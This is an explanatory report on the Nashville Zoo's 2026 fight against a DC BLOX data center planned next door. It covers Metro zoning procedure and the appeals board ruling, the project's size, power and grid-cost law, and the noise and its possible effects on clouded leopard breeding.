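# The Nashville Zoo's Fight Against a Neighboring Data Center

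## The dispute and how Nashville decides what can be built

The Nashville Zoo, a nonprofit in the south of Nashville, Tennessee, has campaigned since June 2026 to keep the Atlanta developer DC BLOX from building a data center next door, on a 24-acre property at 648 Grassmere Park. DC BLOX bought the property in July 2026 for about $23 million. WPLN News (2026) reported that the company estimated the whole project would cost more than $700 million. Mayor Freddie O'Connell and most of the Metro Council side with the zoo. The Council is the legislature of Metro, the combined government of Nashville and Davidson County.

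On December 3, 2026, Metro's Board of Zoning Appeals, which hears challenges to the city zoning official's decisions, sided with the zoo and ruled that DC BLOX cannot go ahead under the old zoning rules (Montesinos, 2026, *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center*). The project must instead meet the data center rules that the Council passed in July, which do not permit a data center on that land. DC BLOX can appeal the ruling in court (Elliott, *Data center planned for Nashville Zoo area faces setback*). That week, the company was also still pursuing a separate federal lawsuit against Metro.

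### The zoo and the building next door

The zoo opened at Grassmere, its present site, in 1997. According to Fortune (2026), it keeps about 350 species, many of them legally protected, and runs a successful breeding program for the clouded leopard, an endangered wild cat from Asian forests. It also houses the Amur leopard, of which fewer than 200 remain in the wild. Zoo animals serve partly as a reserve population for species this scarce, so anything that interferes with their breeding matters beyond the zoo. The zoo was in the middle of an expansion when the dispute began.

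Counts of the zoo's animals vary. Axios' *Opposition to data center near Nashville Zoo grows as city plays catch-up* quoted a June 2026 post on the zoo's website that gave 3,000. In December, Schiavo (2026) gave 3,700 in *Data Center Turned Away From Site Near Nashville Zoo*. Such totals change with births, deaths and transfers, and depend on whether the count includes fish and insects, so the difference is not very surprising. CBS News' *Proposed data center near Nashville Zoo sparks heavy pushback* (2026) gave "more than 3,000 animal species", which would be more than eight times Fortune's number and is almost certainly a slip for 3,000 animals.

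A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. When someone streams a film, pays by card or asks a chatbot a question, these servers store the data, do the computing and send back the result. They run day and night and turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment runs around the clock too. Most operators also keep backup generators on site in case the grid fails. Operators usually describe a data center's size by its electrical capacity in megawatts (millions of watts), because power limits how much computing it can do. Neighbors mostly notice the cooling equipment, generators and lights. DC BLOX describes its Nashville project, at first a building of nearly 70,000 square feet, as support for the local data network and not "an AI factory".

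### Who decides

Five bodies or officials have a hand in what people may build in Nashville, and the dispute has drawn in all of them.

The Metro Council writes the zoning code, which sets out what owners may do with their land, and can change its text or the accompanying map. Metro Nashville's *Administration and Procedures*, the chapter of the code on these powers, lets a property owner, a Council member or the Planning Commission propose a change to the map. A bill must pass three separate votes, called readings. At least ten days before the third, Metro's law director must give the Council an opinion on whether the bill could expose the city to liability. A change takes effect only after the city announces it in a newspaper. These steps take weeks at best, and a developer can file for permits in the meantime.

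The Planning Commission reviews proposed changes to the code or the map and sends a recommendation to the Council, which makes the decision. *Residents fight to keep AI data center campus away from Nashville Zoo* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a hearing on June 11, 2026, when residents packed the commission's chamber. The commission they were addressing could neither grant nor refuse DC BLOX a building permit.

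Joey Hargis, the zoning administrator on Metro's staff, interprets the code, reviews applications, issues zoning permits and enforces the rules, but he does not write them. He has discretion mostly in interpreting the code, above all in deciding which of its categories a proposed building belongs to.

Anyone who thinks the zoning administrator has made a mistake can appeal to the Metropolitan Board of Zoning Appeals. The mayor appoints its seven unpaid members, and the Council confirms them. They serve five-year terms, no more than two in a row, and may not hold public office or work for Metro. Under Tennessee Code's *Powers of board of appeals* (2026), such a board hears claims of error in any "order, requirement, permit, decision, or refusal" by an official who carries out the zoning ordinances. Metro calls this kind of challenge an "Item A" appeal. Most are small. For example, the Metropolitan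 Board of Zoning Appeals' *Docket* (2019) for one August meeting included one from two homeowners after the administrator had refused them a permit for a second house on their lot.

The board sometimes overrules him. In May 2022, as the Nashville Scene reported, neighbors in an affluent subdivision objected that he had let builders put a house 60 feet from the street when most houses nearby stood 80 feet back. No board member disputed that the code allowed 60 feet. The board still sided with the neighbors after a new member broke a 3–3 tie, and one member asked what the board was for if it had to apply the law strictly. Hargis told the board it was acting as a legislature.

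As a last step, the losing side can ask a court for a writ of certiorari, an order that brings the board's record before a judge. Under the test stated by the Tennessee Court of Appeals, the judge considers only whether the board exceeded its jurisdiction or acted illegally, arbitrarily or fraudulently, and whether any material evidence supports its decision, rather than deciding the zoning question afresh. In the Court of Appeals case *Richard A. Demonbreun v. Metropolitan Board of Zoning Appeals* (2011), for example, a businessman had sought this review in the Davidson County Circuit Court after the board refused to let him host events at a house in a residential neighborhood.

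This test favors whoever won before the board, which in December 2026 was the zoo, but the board can still lose in court. When it revoked a permit for a sign on a WeWork office building, the trial court held that it had acted arbitrarily. On appeal, Judge McBrayer agreed in a separate opinion in *150 4th Ave N Tenant LLC dba WeWork v. The Metropolitan Nashville*. A ruling like the one of May 2022 is even easier to challenge, because when the board concedes that the official read the law correctly, the other side can argue that the board acted illegally. Metro had 60 days to go to court over that decision. If DC BLOX has the same time, counted from the day of the December ruling, its deadline is February 1, 2027.

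### The path of an ordinary permit

Many buildings in Nashville go up without a vote by any elected official. *General Provisions and Definitions*, a chapter of Metro Nashville's code, provides for an official map that assigns every property the code covers to a zone. The code lists the uses allowed in each zone.

Suppose a firm wants to build a warehouse in an industrial zone. It applies to Metro's codes department for a permit and submits its drawings. The zoning administrator works out which of the uses listed in the code the drawings show, a step planners call use classification, and checks whether the zone allows that use. If it does, he checks that the plans meet the code's other rules, such as those on height, parking and distance from the street, and that the firm has any approvals it needs from other departments. Then he can issue the zoning permit. After the firm builds the warehouse,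 he certifies that it complies.

The warehouse needs no vote because the Council already decided which uses to allow in that zone when it wrote the code. An owner who wants a use the zone does not permit has to request a change to the map, which goes to the Planning Commission, then to a public hearing, then to the Council for a vote. A few uses instead need a special exception from the Board of Zoning Appeals, as the businessman's events did.

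This arrangement lets owners know before they buy what they may build, and it spares the Council from debating every shop and shed. But a project can get far along before the neighbors hear of it, because the ordinary process does not require developers to present their plans to them. *Zoo, Mayor's Office Say DC BLOX Failed to Engage Before Backlash* (Pipitone, 2026) reports that the mayor's office met with DC BLOX in March 2026 and declined to offer it incentives. The zoo's leaders did not raise the alarm publicly until June.

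### The missing definition

The whole system depends on the administrator's first step, which is to assign a project to a category, and no category fit this one well. In June 2026 Metro's zoning code did not define "data center", so a data center had to go into whichever existing category fit best. Councilmember Rollin Horton, who introduced the bill to fill the gap, told Axios that Metro had no rules or restrictions on data centers at all.

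Hargis first classified the project as an office, then as a warehouse. He explained the change in a November 10 letter to the board, quoted in Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026). He had treated the project as an office after discussing the general concept with DC BLOX in March, but changed the classification after receiving construction floor plans on July 17. The plans, he wrote, showed "overwhelmingly warehouse storage for computers" with a few small offices. The zone permits both offices and warehouses, so under either classification the project could follow the ordinary path, without a hearing or vote.

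Courtney Johnston, the Council member whose district includes the zoo, thought the office label was wrong. She argued that because the code had no data center category, its category for telecommunications facilities was a closer fit. She filed an Item A appeal, which Council members rarely do, and the zoo filed its own. By the time the board heard the two cases, the dispute was over the warehouse classification.

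Hargis's choice is more defensible than it may sound, because a data center consists largely of equipment in racks and can pass for a warehouse from the road. But stored goods need little power and make no noise, while servers need a great deal of electricity and constant cooling, and neighbors object to both. The code's categories did not account for this difference. Hargis more or less conceded this in his letter, writing that he would have called the project a data center if the new rules had been in force when DC BLOX applied.

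Because of this gap, the fight quickly spread beyond one classification. In July the Council added data centers to the code, and it also passed a moratorium, a temporary pause on permits for a type of building. Zoo officials cited by News Channel 5 Nashville said the pause held up demolition and building permits for the site until at least December 1. DC BLOX answered that it had vested rights, a developer's legal right to be judged by the rules in force at an earlier date, such as the day it applied for a permit. If the company is right, the new rules came too late to apply to its project.

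Meanwhile, the mayor turned to eminent domain, a government's power to take private land for public use in return for compensation. This power does not depend on the building's classification. The Council backed him 27 to 5, according to CoStar News' *Nashville uses eminent domain to block data center near zoo* (2026). A week later, Akers reported in *DC BLOX Sues Metro Over Data Center Moratorium* that the company had sued over the pause.

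When the appeals reached the board on December 3, the missing definition and the claim of vested rights had become a single question. Focal News' *Nashville Zoo Data Center Fight Heads to Zoning Appeals Hearing* (2026) explains why the answer matters. According to Horton, the new rules require a data center of this type to be at least half a mile from the zoo, and this one would be right beside it.

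### Main dates in 2026

- March: The mayor's office meets DC BLOX and declines to offer incentives; Hargis classes the early concept as an office.
- June 11: Residents fill a public hearing in the Planning Commission's chamber to oppose the project.
- July 7: The Council holds a public hearing that lasts seven hours, by the count of Akers (2026), in *Metro Council Moves Forward With Crackdown on Data Centers*.
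- July 17: Hargis receives the construction floor plans and reclassifies the project as a warehouse.
- July 21: The date set for the Council's final vote on the data center rules, which pass before the end of the month.
- July 24: Praino (2026), in *Nashville Zoo Rejects DC Blox Data Center MOU*, reports that the zoo has turned down a compromise.
- August 5: The Council votes to let the city take the land by eminent domain.
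- August 12: News breaks that DC BLOX has sued Metro over the moratorium.
- November 10: Hargis writes to the board that Metro cannot apply the new rules to the project.
- December 3: The Board of Zoning Appeals rules that the project must meet the new rules.

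## What DC BLOX planned to build beside the zoo

The plan before the Board of Zoning Appeals in December 2026 was for a single building, somewhat larger than a football field. Engineering reports for the same site also showed a second building nearly four times that size. News reports gave very different figures for the project, mostly because they were referring to different buildings.

### The site and the first building

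The land is in Grassmere Business Park, an industrial park that has had office buildings since the mid-1980s. It covers 23.49 acres, which most reports round to 24, and Metro's zoning map puts it in the Industrial Warehouse District. The lot has two office buildings. Asurion, a phone insurer, used to occupy the property (Bavto, 2026, *Nashville Authorizes Eminent Domain for DC BLOX Site Near Zoo*).

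Part of one of these buildings is already a data center, according to DC BLOX. *America's AI hunger has reached the Nashville Zoo* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes it as much smaller than the planned one and refers to it in the past tense, so it may no longer be running. Either way, it is a weak precedent because a computer room inside an office block does not need the outdoor machinery of a building made for servers.

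In its permit application, DC BLOX proposed a one-story building of 69,220 square feet with a capacity of 10 MW, as Nashville Scene reported on July 20 in *Data Center Company Pays $23 Million for Zoo-Area Site*. The 1.6 acres in the headline of Ferreira (2026), *Nashville Zoo pushes back on 1.6-acre data center build near animal habitats*, is the floor area of this first building, which would cover about 7 percent of the lot.

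Racks of servers and network equipment would fill most of the building. To cool them, DC BLOX plans a closed loop, which works roughly like a car radiator. Water picks up heat from the equipment, releases it to the outside air and circulates again. Many data centers instead let water evaporate, which cools well but uses the water up. DC BLOX says it would fill its loop once from the public supply and would not need to top it up, so the building would use about as much water as a typical commercial building.

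The company gives no figure in gallons, so the claim is hard to check, but it is plausible for this design. *Tennessee bill gives data centers ability to self-power with limited regulation* (Stephenson, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a 100 MW data center could use as much water as 2,600 US households. By that ratio, the first building could use as much as 260 households, though a true closed loop should need much less. The drawback is that a closed loop relies on fans and chillers instead of evaporation to remove heat. They use electricity and make noise, and the zoo is worried about the noise.

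The backup generators would burn diesel. DC BLOX says they would run only during outages and for brief monthly tests, within federal and local air quality limits. That might mean a few hours in an ordinary year, but they could run for much longer in an outage like the one in January 2026, when Winter Storm Fern left hundreds of thousands of customers without power. The company also says the site would use "no hazardous materials", which seems to conflict with storing diesel fuel there.

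DC BLOX would build concrete walls and plant a buffer of trees or shrubs between the building and the zoo. It has also offered to commit by contract to a noise limit at the property line. According to the Nashville Scene, Metro's stormwater permit documents show that the site drains directly onto the zoo's property, where the drainage system is already deteriorating.

### The second building and the conflicting figures

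The first sign of a larger plan came on June 8, 2026, in *Proposed Data Center Near Zoo Could Be Larger Than Initially Reported* (Akers, 2026). The July 20 article in the Nashville Scene described engineering reports that showed a possible three-story, 40 MW building, an electrical substation, parking lots and a guard house. Quiroz-Gutierrez had already reported on June 30 that the later building would have 261,000 square feet.

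The first building would have 10 MW of capacity and the second 40 MW, which add up to the 50 MW given for the full campus. The floor areas support this reading. Each building would have roughly 150 watts per square foot, as one would expect if the same company designed both for the same kind of use.

Data Center Map's *DC BLOX Nashville Campus*, an industry directory listing, describes two buildings with a combined 50 MW but gives their total area as 69,220 square feet, which is the area of the first building alone. This error makes the campus's power per square foot look nearly five times as high as it is. The listing also gives the substation's area as about 72,000 square feet, slightly more than the first building's, and includes DC BLOX's plan to demolish the two existing offices.

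It is less clear whether the company still wants the second building. In July, according to the zoo's spokesperson, quoted by Praino, it offered to give up the 40 MW expansion as part of a compromise, which the zoo refused. By August 10, Bavto was describing the company's public proposal as only the 10 MW building. DC BLOX's project page also lists a single building, but its wording, "the DC BLOX campus will include", doesn't rule out others. Most of the 24-acre lot would be left over, so the company could apply to build there later unless an agreement or a zoning rule stopped it.

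DC BLOX lists the project's capital investment as "$380 Million+" on the page that describes only the first building. WPLN (2026) reported that the company estimated a total of more than $700 million. The smaller figure probably covers the first building and the larger one the full campus, but neither source breaks its number down.

This reading is open to some doubt because the first building would cost $38 million per megawatt and the second, with the remaining $320 million, only $8 million. Shared costs such as the land and the substation would fall mostly on the first phase, but they probably do not explain a gap that large. The $380 million may include servers that tenants would install, or the two estimates may rest on different assumptions. Both are minimums, so they do not strictly contradict each other.

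### How much electricity it would use

If the first building drew 10 MW around the clock, it would use 87,600 megawatt-hours a year, as much electricity as about 6,300 Tennessee homes. The full campus, at a constant 50 MW, would use 438,000 megawatt-hours, as much as about 31,600 homes. These comparisons are based on the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*, which lists average use for a Tennessee home as 1,154 kilowatt-hours a month, or 13.848 megawatt-hours a year.

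| | First building | Second building | Full campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 1 | 3 | – |
| Floor area (square feet) | 69,220 | 261,000 | about 330,000, without the substation |
| Capacity | 10 MW | 40 MW | 50 MW |
| Electricity per year at full load (megawatt-hours) | 87,600 | 350,400 | 438,000 |
| Equivalent in Tennessee homes | 6,300 | 25,300 | 31,600 |
| Reported cost | over $380 million (probably) | – | over $700 million (probably) |

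Data centers rarely run at full load all year, so these numbers may be too high. But they could also be too low, because developers sometimes quote only the power that reaches the servers, and DC BLOX has not specified whether its 10 MW includes cooling. If it does not, and cooling and other equipment added 30 percent, for example, the first building would use as much electricity as about 8,200 homes.

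Comparisons with households also depend on where the homes are, which a count of "US households" doesn't show. Tennessee homes use a lot of electricity. In Colorado, where the average home uses 674 kilowatt-hours a month, the same 10 MW would equal about 10,800 homes.

The project would use little electricity compared with the whole state. Utilities sold about 103 million megawatt-hours in Tennessee in 2024, according to EIA's *Tennessee Electricity Profile 2024* (2025). The full campus would add about 0.4 percent to that, and the first building less than 0.1 percent. The strain on the grid comes from many such projects together. Data centers' electricity use in the Tennessee Valley region grew sevenfold between 2020 and 2025, according to a report by the think tank ThinkTennessee cited in the Nashville Scene. A local substation or power line can also reach capacity long before the state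 runs short of power, which is presumably why the plan for the full campus includes its own substation.

### Neither "mega" nor clearly AI

On June 10, the technology site TechRadar published *Nashville Zoo leads fight against mega AI data center* (Hale, 2026). The full headline also gave the building's size, 69,000 square feet, which should have raised doubts about calling it "mega".

The largest AI data centers of 2026 are much bigger, and one of them, Colossus 2, is also in Tennessee, in Memphis. *Satellite Explorer*, a tracker run by the research group Epoch AI, estimated in June 2026 that Colossus 2 had at least 830 MW of power for its AI servers alone. That is 83 times the capacity of the first Nashville building and nearly 17 times that of the full campus. Stephenson uses a looser standard, under which large data centers that can support AI draw upward of 100 MW, but the full campus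 would be only half that size. It would still be a big industrial building to a neighbor, but the industry would not consider it a mega data center.

The "AI" half of the label is harder to judge. DC BLOX told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the building would be "a digital connectivity hub and not … a large AI factory". The industry uses "AI factory" to mean a data center built mainly to train or run AI models. A connectivity hub is where internet providers, cloud companies and other networks link up and exchange traffic, with servers nearby to shorten the distance data travels. DC BLOX does run this kind of business, selling network services and fiber-optic lines as well as server space.

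But its statement is about the building's main purpose and doesn't rule out some AI work. Tenants in a shared data center usually bring their own equipment, and one could well install servers that run a chatbot for users in Tennessee.

The design doesn't rule out AI use either. Commercial Property Executive describes another DC BLOX campus, in Georgia, as ready for high-density AI, with 120 MW for servers in 750,000 square feet. That comes to 160 watts per square foot, only slightly more than in Nashville. The comparison is rough because the Nashville figure may include cooling, but it suggests that the two campuses differ more in size and intended tenants than in the kind of building.

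DC BLOX has not named any customer for Nashville, but its other projects may indicate the kind it would serve. Nelson reported in *DC BLOX to Develop 68-Acre Data Center Campus in Metro Atlanta* that the company planned to start its Atlanta East campus with 10 MW for an undisclosed "hyperscale" client, meaning one of the giant cloud or internet companies, with room to add up to 120 MW for others. In a press release, DC BLOX (2024) described four southeastern sites, including Atlanta East, that would together provide 25 MW for that client and up to 160 MW for other tenants.

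A 10 MW building in Nashville with room for another 40 MW follows the same pattern, so a large cloud company is a reasonable guess for the first tenant. If that guess is right, the phrase "local data network infrastructure" would accurately describe what the building does but would be somewhat misleading about whom it serves.

### The company and its money

DC BLOX says it has 23 data centers in operation or development, all or nearly all in the Southeast. It has operated one in Chattanooga since 2017. A group of investors owns the company. WPLN names one of them, Future Standard, which manages more than $90 billion in assets.

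The company builds largely with borrowed money. By July 2026 it had arranged more than $1.5 billion in loans for its data centers across the country. Earlier that year it also obtained about $240 million in "holdco" financing from Global Infrastructure Partners, a subsidiary of the investment firm BlackRock. A holdco lender typically finances the parent company rather than lending against a particular building, and accepts more risk in return for a higher interest rate.

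With this much credit, DC BLOX can afford a long court fight, but $700 million would still be a large commitment, equal to almost half of those loans. Delay is also expensive for a borrower, so the zoo and the city have some leverage.

### What Nashville would get out of it

The company's strongest argument is about taxes. It says the building would generate a lot of property tax and need few public services, since a data center adds no schoolchildren and little traffic. It does not say how much tax, but the general claim is believable because the company puts its investment at $380 million, more than 16 times the $23 million it paid for the land and the two offices. Servers lose value quickly, so the tax on them would shrink unless tenants kept replacing them. Any tax breaks would also reduce the total. Tennessee gives tax credits to some data centers, and DC BLOX has not said whether it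 would seek any.

The argument about jobs is weaker. DC BLOX expects hundreds of construction workers at the peak and then "a small on-site team". It adds that each direct data center job creates 7.4 indirect jobs, a figure from the research arm of CBRE, a commercial real estate company. If the team numbered 20, that would mean 148 indirect jobs, though not necessarily in Nashville. CBRE's figure is also an industry average, and DC BLOX offers no estimate for this building. A small team is not many permanent jobs for a 24-acre site in a growing city, and a warehouse or an office park might well employ more people.

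DC BLOX also argues that the region needs the data center. It says that Middle Tennessee's population has grown fast and that places without enough digital infrastructure may get slower and less reliable service. When the country singer Brad Paisley criticized the project, the company replied that such infrastructure lets artists like him stream their music to the world. This is true of data centers in general, but it doesn't show that Nashville has too few of them. The area already had 25 in operation or under construction in April 2026, according to a Data Center Map count that Stephenson cites. That count doesn't show whether the area needs more, because some of the buildings may be full or poorly connected. Traffic measurements or vacancy rates would be better evidence, but DC BLOX includes neither on its project page.

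Even if the hub is needed, it doesn't necessarily have to be beside a zoo. The company says that the land is industrial and that other businesses allowed there would disturb the neighbors more. A busy freight warehouse would certainly bring more trucks, but probably not a bank of diesel generators or cooling equipment that runs all night.

### Who would pay for the grid connection

A new data center may need power lines, transformers or a substation, and if the utility pays for them, its other customers can end up covering the cost. DC BLOX tells Nashville residents not to worry about this, citing HB1847, a state law that Governor Bill Lee signed in 2026. The company says the law makes data centers pay the full cost of the utility infrastructure they need and forbids utilities, including Nashville Electric Service, from raising other customers' rates because of a data center's demand.

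Both statements describe the bill as introduced, before the legislature replaced its entire text. As amended, the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1847* (2026) applies only to a building with a projected peak demand of 50 MW or more during its first three years of operation. WKRN's *New Tennessee law requires data centers to pay for their own electricity* and Stephenson and Wadhwani's *Lee signs onto Trump data center cost protection pledge* (2026) confirm that threshold in their coverage of the enacted law. The first Nashville building, at 10 MW, falls far below it.

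The full campus would probably fall outside the definition too. The definition refers to "a building", and the campus's two buildings, at 10 MW and 40 MW, would reach 50 MW only together.

A second exemption might apply. The law exempts facilities that telecommunications or internet providers own or operate, if those facilities mainly support their networks. Whether DC BLOX counts as such a provider is a legal question, but the more accurate its description of the project as a connectivity hub is, the stronger its claim to this exemption would be.

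For the large data centers it does cover, the law is also weaker than the original bill. The general rule is that a utility may not absorb the cost of electrical infrastructure built to serve a data center. But the utility may treat part of that cost as a general improvement to its system, and so spread it over all its customers, if four conditions hold:

- The work goes beyond what the data center needs.
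- The utility can use the improvements to serve other customers too.
- The costs arise from repairing, maintaining or replacing equipment that someone other than the utility originally paid for.
- The utility follows its existing policies on sharing costs.

State Representative Justin Pearson, a Memphis Democrat, objected that a power company could raise rates just by declaring that a project benefits residents. The exception as written is narrower, because all four conditions must be met, and the third seems to exclude an entirely new line.

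His worry about rates has some basis, though. Tennessee House Republicans write in *Rep. Lowell Russell outlines new data center regulation law* (2026) that utilities may allocate such costs only if existing customers' rates do not rise. But the bill's text applies that condition to repayments to a data center owner who has paid for equipment up front, and does not include it among the four conditions for spreading costs. Where the law conflicts with the terms of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that generates most of the state's power, the Authority's terms prevail.

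The House passed the bill 76 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 0, and it took effect as soon as Lee signed it. DC BLOX's account of the bill is therefore wrong on both points for its proposed building. Nashville's customers would not necessarily pay, since utilities commonly charge large new customers for their connections anyway. But the protection would come from Nashville Electric Service's own policies and from DC BLOX's July promise to pay its fair share for energy.

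## The zoo's case that the data center would harm its animals

The Nashville Zoo worries mainly that noise and light from the data center would upset its animals and, above all, disrupt the breeding of its clouded leopards. It also fears for a protected crayfish in a nearby stream. Bragg, in *The Nashville Zoo has become an unlikely battleground*, quotes the zoo's chief executive, Rick Schwartz: "We're not against data centers; we're just against it here." The zoo had hoped to buy part of the land itself.

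DC BLOX says that good design will address these concerns and that there is no evidence the building would harm the zoo. The zoo treats that lack of evidence as a reason to keep the building away. Neil Carter, who teaches environmental science at the University of Michigan, told Bragg that there are almost no data on the noise and light from data centers or on their effects, which makes it hard to predict the outcome here with confidence.

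### How close the building would be

The Nashville Zoo petition warns of a data center "just feet away" from its collection. That is fair for the land, which borders the zoo, but not for the building. *Nashville Zoo becomes new front against data centers* (Klawans, 2026) cites officials who told NBC News that the data center would stand about 50 yards from the zoo's boundary, and a New York Times report that the clouded leopards' breeding enclosure is about 320 feet from DC BLOX's property line.

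If both are right, at least 470 feet (143 meters) would separate the building from the breeding enclosure, though outdoor machinery could stand closer. The Next Web's *Nashville Zoo says a proposed AI data centre …* instead puts the site 50 yards from the animal enclosures. That is hard to reconcile with the other reports, because zoo officials say the leopard exhibit is closest to the site. Either the public exhibit is much nearer the boundary than the breeding enclosure is, or someone mistook the 50 yards to the boundary for the distance to the animals.

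### What 65 decibels would mean

DC BLOX offers to commit by contract to no more than 65 dB(A) at the property line, and says the site's existing zoning limit is 85. The unit dB(A) is the decibel weighted to match human hearing. Acentech (2025), an acoustics consultancy, explains that decibels measure on a logarithmic scale how far pressure fluctuations in the air exceed a fixed reference. Every increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound power, so 85 decibels has a hundred times the sound power of 65 and would sound roughly four times as loud to a person.

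The offer is a real concession compared with what zoning allowed, but 85 decibels is a very lenient standard. Workplace health experts recommend hearing protection for people exposed to about that level for a full shift.

Sound also weakens with distance. In the open, the level from a small source drops by 20 log10(d2/d1) decibels as the listener moves from distance d1 to d2, or 6 decibels for each doubling. If, for illustration, the cooling equipment stood 20 meters inside the property line and produced exactly 65 dB(A) at the line, an enclosure 45 meters from the equipment would receive 65 − 20 log10(45/20), or about 58 dB(A), before accounting for any wall. The leopards' breeding enclosure, 320 feet beyond the line, would receive about 50 dB(A).

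| Illustrative location | Distance from equipment | With 65 dB(A) at the line | With 85 dB(A) at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property line | 20 m | 65 | 85 |
| A nearby enclosure | 45 m | 58 | 78 |
| Leopard breeding enclosure | 118 m | 50 | 70 |

These numbers depend on where the equipment stands. Equipment 50 yards inside the line would have to be louder to produce 65 dB(A) at the line, and the noise reaching the leopards would then be about 55 dB(A) instead of 50.

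A proper sound model accounts for much more than distance. Ramboll's *Preliminary Sound Modeling Report* (2023), written for a data center in Fairfax County, Virginia, also includes the direction in which machines emit sound, the buildings and hills in the way, and absorption by the ground and air. Most of these factors would lower the figures in the table. But at close range, sound from a long row of fans fades more slowly with distance than sound from a single small source.

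DC BLOX also makes the stronger claim that the project would "not add perceivable incremental sound at the property line", on the grounds that 65 dB(A) is within the general range of background sound in the area. This doesn't follow, because two equal sounds together are 3 decibels louder than either alone. Adding 65 dB(A) of machinery noise to a 65 dB(A) background makes 68, a difference most people can just notice. If the background fell to 50 at night, the machinery would raise the sound level by 15 decibels. To be imperceptible, the machinery would have to be roughly 6 decibels quieter than the lowest background level. The company's project page gives no background measurements, so readers can't tell how wrong the claim is.

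### Whether anyone has modeled the noise

The permit file contains little evidence about noise. The Nashville Scene reported in June 2026 that the project had passed a noise review, with no supporting documents provided. The zoo objects to the lack of evidence in its petition: "No one has shared studies or environmental impact assessments. Just their word." DC BLOX's project page for Nashville doesn't cite a sound study either.

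The company did obtain a noise estimate for a different site that month. Epsilon Associates' *Acoustic Letter of Opinion* (2026) covers a 78 MW data center that DC BLOX plans in Indianapolis, with the same target of 65 dBA at the property line. The engineers counted 89 rooftop cooling units and 56 generators on the ground. They first assumed that every machine was running at full load and that only distance weakened the sound, which gave results far over the target. After roughly adjusting for the buildings in the way and the spacing between machines, they estimated 61 to 72 dBA at the property line, depending on the side.

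The worst side was thus 7 decibels over the limit. Epsilon Associates concluded that the project still had "clear potential" to meet it. The firm also recommended measuring the existing background sound and said DC BLOX would commission a detailed three-dimensional model.

The first Nashville building would have about an eighth of the capacity of the Indianapolis project. If it used the same cooling units in proportion to its capacity, it would need about 11. Each unit has a sound power of 100 dBA, so 11 of them would produce about 69 dB(A) at 50 yards with nothing in between. This estimate is crude, since DC BLOX may choose other machines and a different layout, but it suggests that the company could keep its promise with screens or quieter fans and might break it without them.

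Acentech advises developers to set a sound goal before they design a data center, because it is too late once neighbors complain. DC BLOX has set one here, which counts in its favor. But an offer to sign a contract isn't binding until the contract exists, and a limit at the property line is useful only if noise is measured well enough to show whether the company meets it. The company says it will test its noise levels but doesn't say how often or who would see the results.

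### What the animals would hear

The "(A)" in dB(A) stands for a correction that mimics the human ear. People hear low notes poorly, so the correction discounts them heavily. It subtracts about 26 decibels at 63 hertz, a deep hum, so a 91-decibel hum at that pitch counts as only 65 dB(A). It also discounts very high notes, and sounds above the range of human hearing hardly register.

A site that meets the limit could therefore sound much louder to animals that hear differently from people. Domestic cats, for example, hear well above the human range. Low-frequency sound is probably the bigger problem, however, because it travels farther than high-pitched sound and gets through barriers more easily.

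In *Site Visit Data and Observations*, a presentation on data center noise in Virginia, Nelson (2025) distinguishes the physics of sound from hearing, which happens in the ear, and listening, which is subjective. Sound meters measure the physical fluctuations and imitate some aspects of human hearing, not the hearing of a leopard or an elephant.

Heather Kostick of the Penn Center for Science, Sustainability, and the Media told Bragg that animals can usually feel the low hum of a data center and that it can alter their behavior. The zoo keeps elephants and cassowaries, which she said communicate through low-frequency vibrations. If she is right, a hum could interfere with their calls even where measured sound levels are modest.

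DC BLOX's *Noise, Infrasound & Our Data Centers* (2026), a fact sheet for Indianapolis, addresses this sort of worry. It attributes humming to sites with low-cost cooling, such as crypto mines, and says no research has shown that data centers in general produce infrasound, which is sound too low for most people to hear. There is so little data that the absence of findings isn't very reassuring. The zoo's argument also doesn't depend on infrasound, because a hum that people can hear can still be low enough to interfere with an elephant's calls.

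The hum would also differ from the noise these animals already live with, because cooling equipment runs all night. The zoo's visitors, who numbered 1.4 million in 2025, leave at closing time, and the noise of a passing truck lasts only seconds. A steady sound can mask quieter ones, such as a cub's cry, for as long as it continues. But animals often get used to a constant sound more easily than to sudden bangs, and it is unclear which effect would matter more for clouded leopards.

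Demolishing the two existing offices and building the data center would cause sudden bangs. DC BLOX promises to work with contractors and officials to "minimize disruption" but gives no details. The zoo can't object to construction as such, because it is about to do a lot of its own. In ABC11's *Nashville Zoo fights proposed data center next door* (2026), Schwartz describes a planned $65 million Indonesian exhibit, which will include clouded leopards. However, the zoo can schedule its own loud work around animal births, which it can't do with a neighbor's construction.

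### Stress and breeding in clouded leopards

The zoo's case centers on its leopards. Schwartz says they are "very sensitive to mechanical noises and light infiltration". He also says the zoo, which recently had its 50th cub, has bred more of them than anyone else in the world. Bragg says no other institution in the United States bred the species successfully in the latest season.

The program relies on raising clouded leopard cubs by hand. Parents often neglect their young, so keepers feed the cubs and gradually get them used to the sights and sounds of people. Hand-rearing also lets keepers pair males and females early, which makes them less aggressive toward each other and leads to more successful breeding. Zoo officials fear that constant noise and vibration could interfere with future reproduction. The zoo also takes part in breeding programs for other species, according to TechRadar.

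The Center for Biological Diversity and the Southern Environmental Law Center, two environmental groups, set out the scientific case most fully in a letter to DC BLOX on June 25, 2026, titled *Environmental Concerns With Respect to Proposed Grassmere Park Data Center*. The letter cites a good deal of research, but little of it concerns situations like Nashville's.

The broadest source is a review by Shannon and colleagues (2016) of two decades of research on noise and wildlife. According to the letter, the review found that industrial noise reduces reproductive efficiency and increases physiological stress in mammals. This general finding about mammals makes harm to the leopards plausible, but it doesn't establish how 50 or 55 dB(A) would affect them.

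The letter cites a 2015 Smithsonian interview with the researcher Janine Brown as evidence that captive clouded leopards can suffer significant stress and breed poorly when people disturb them a lot or keep them in unsuitable enclosures. The interview covers the relevant species and harm, but the disturbance it describes is human activity. A machine behind a wall a hundred meters or more away may or may not have a similar effect.

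The letter also cites Shipp and colleagues (2024), but only for their remark that clouded leopards are "notoriously difficult to manage under human care". They compared hormone traces in the feces of a single female and found that estrogen and stress hormones rose and fell together, a result with no direct bearing on noise.

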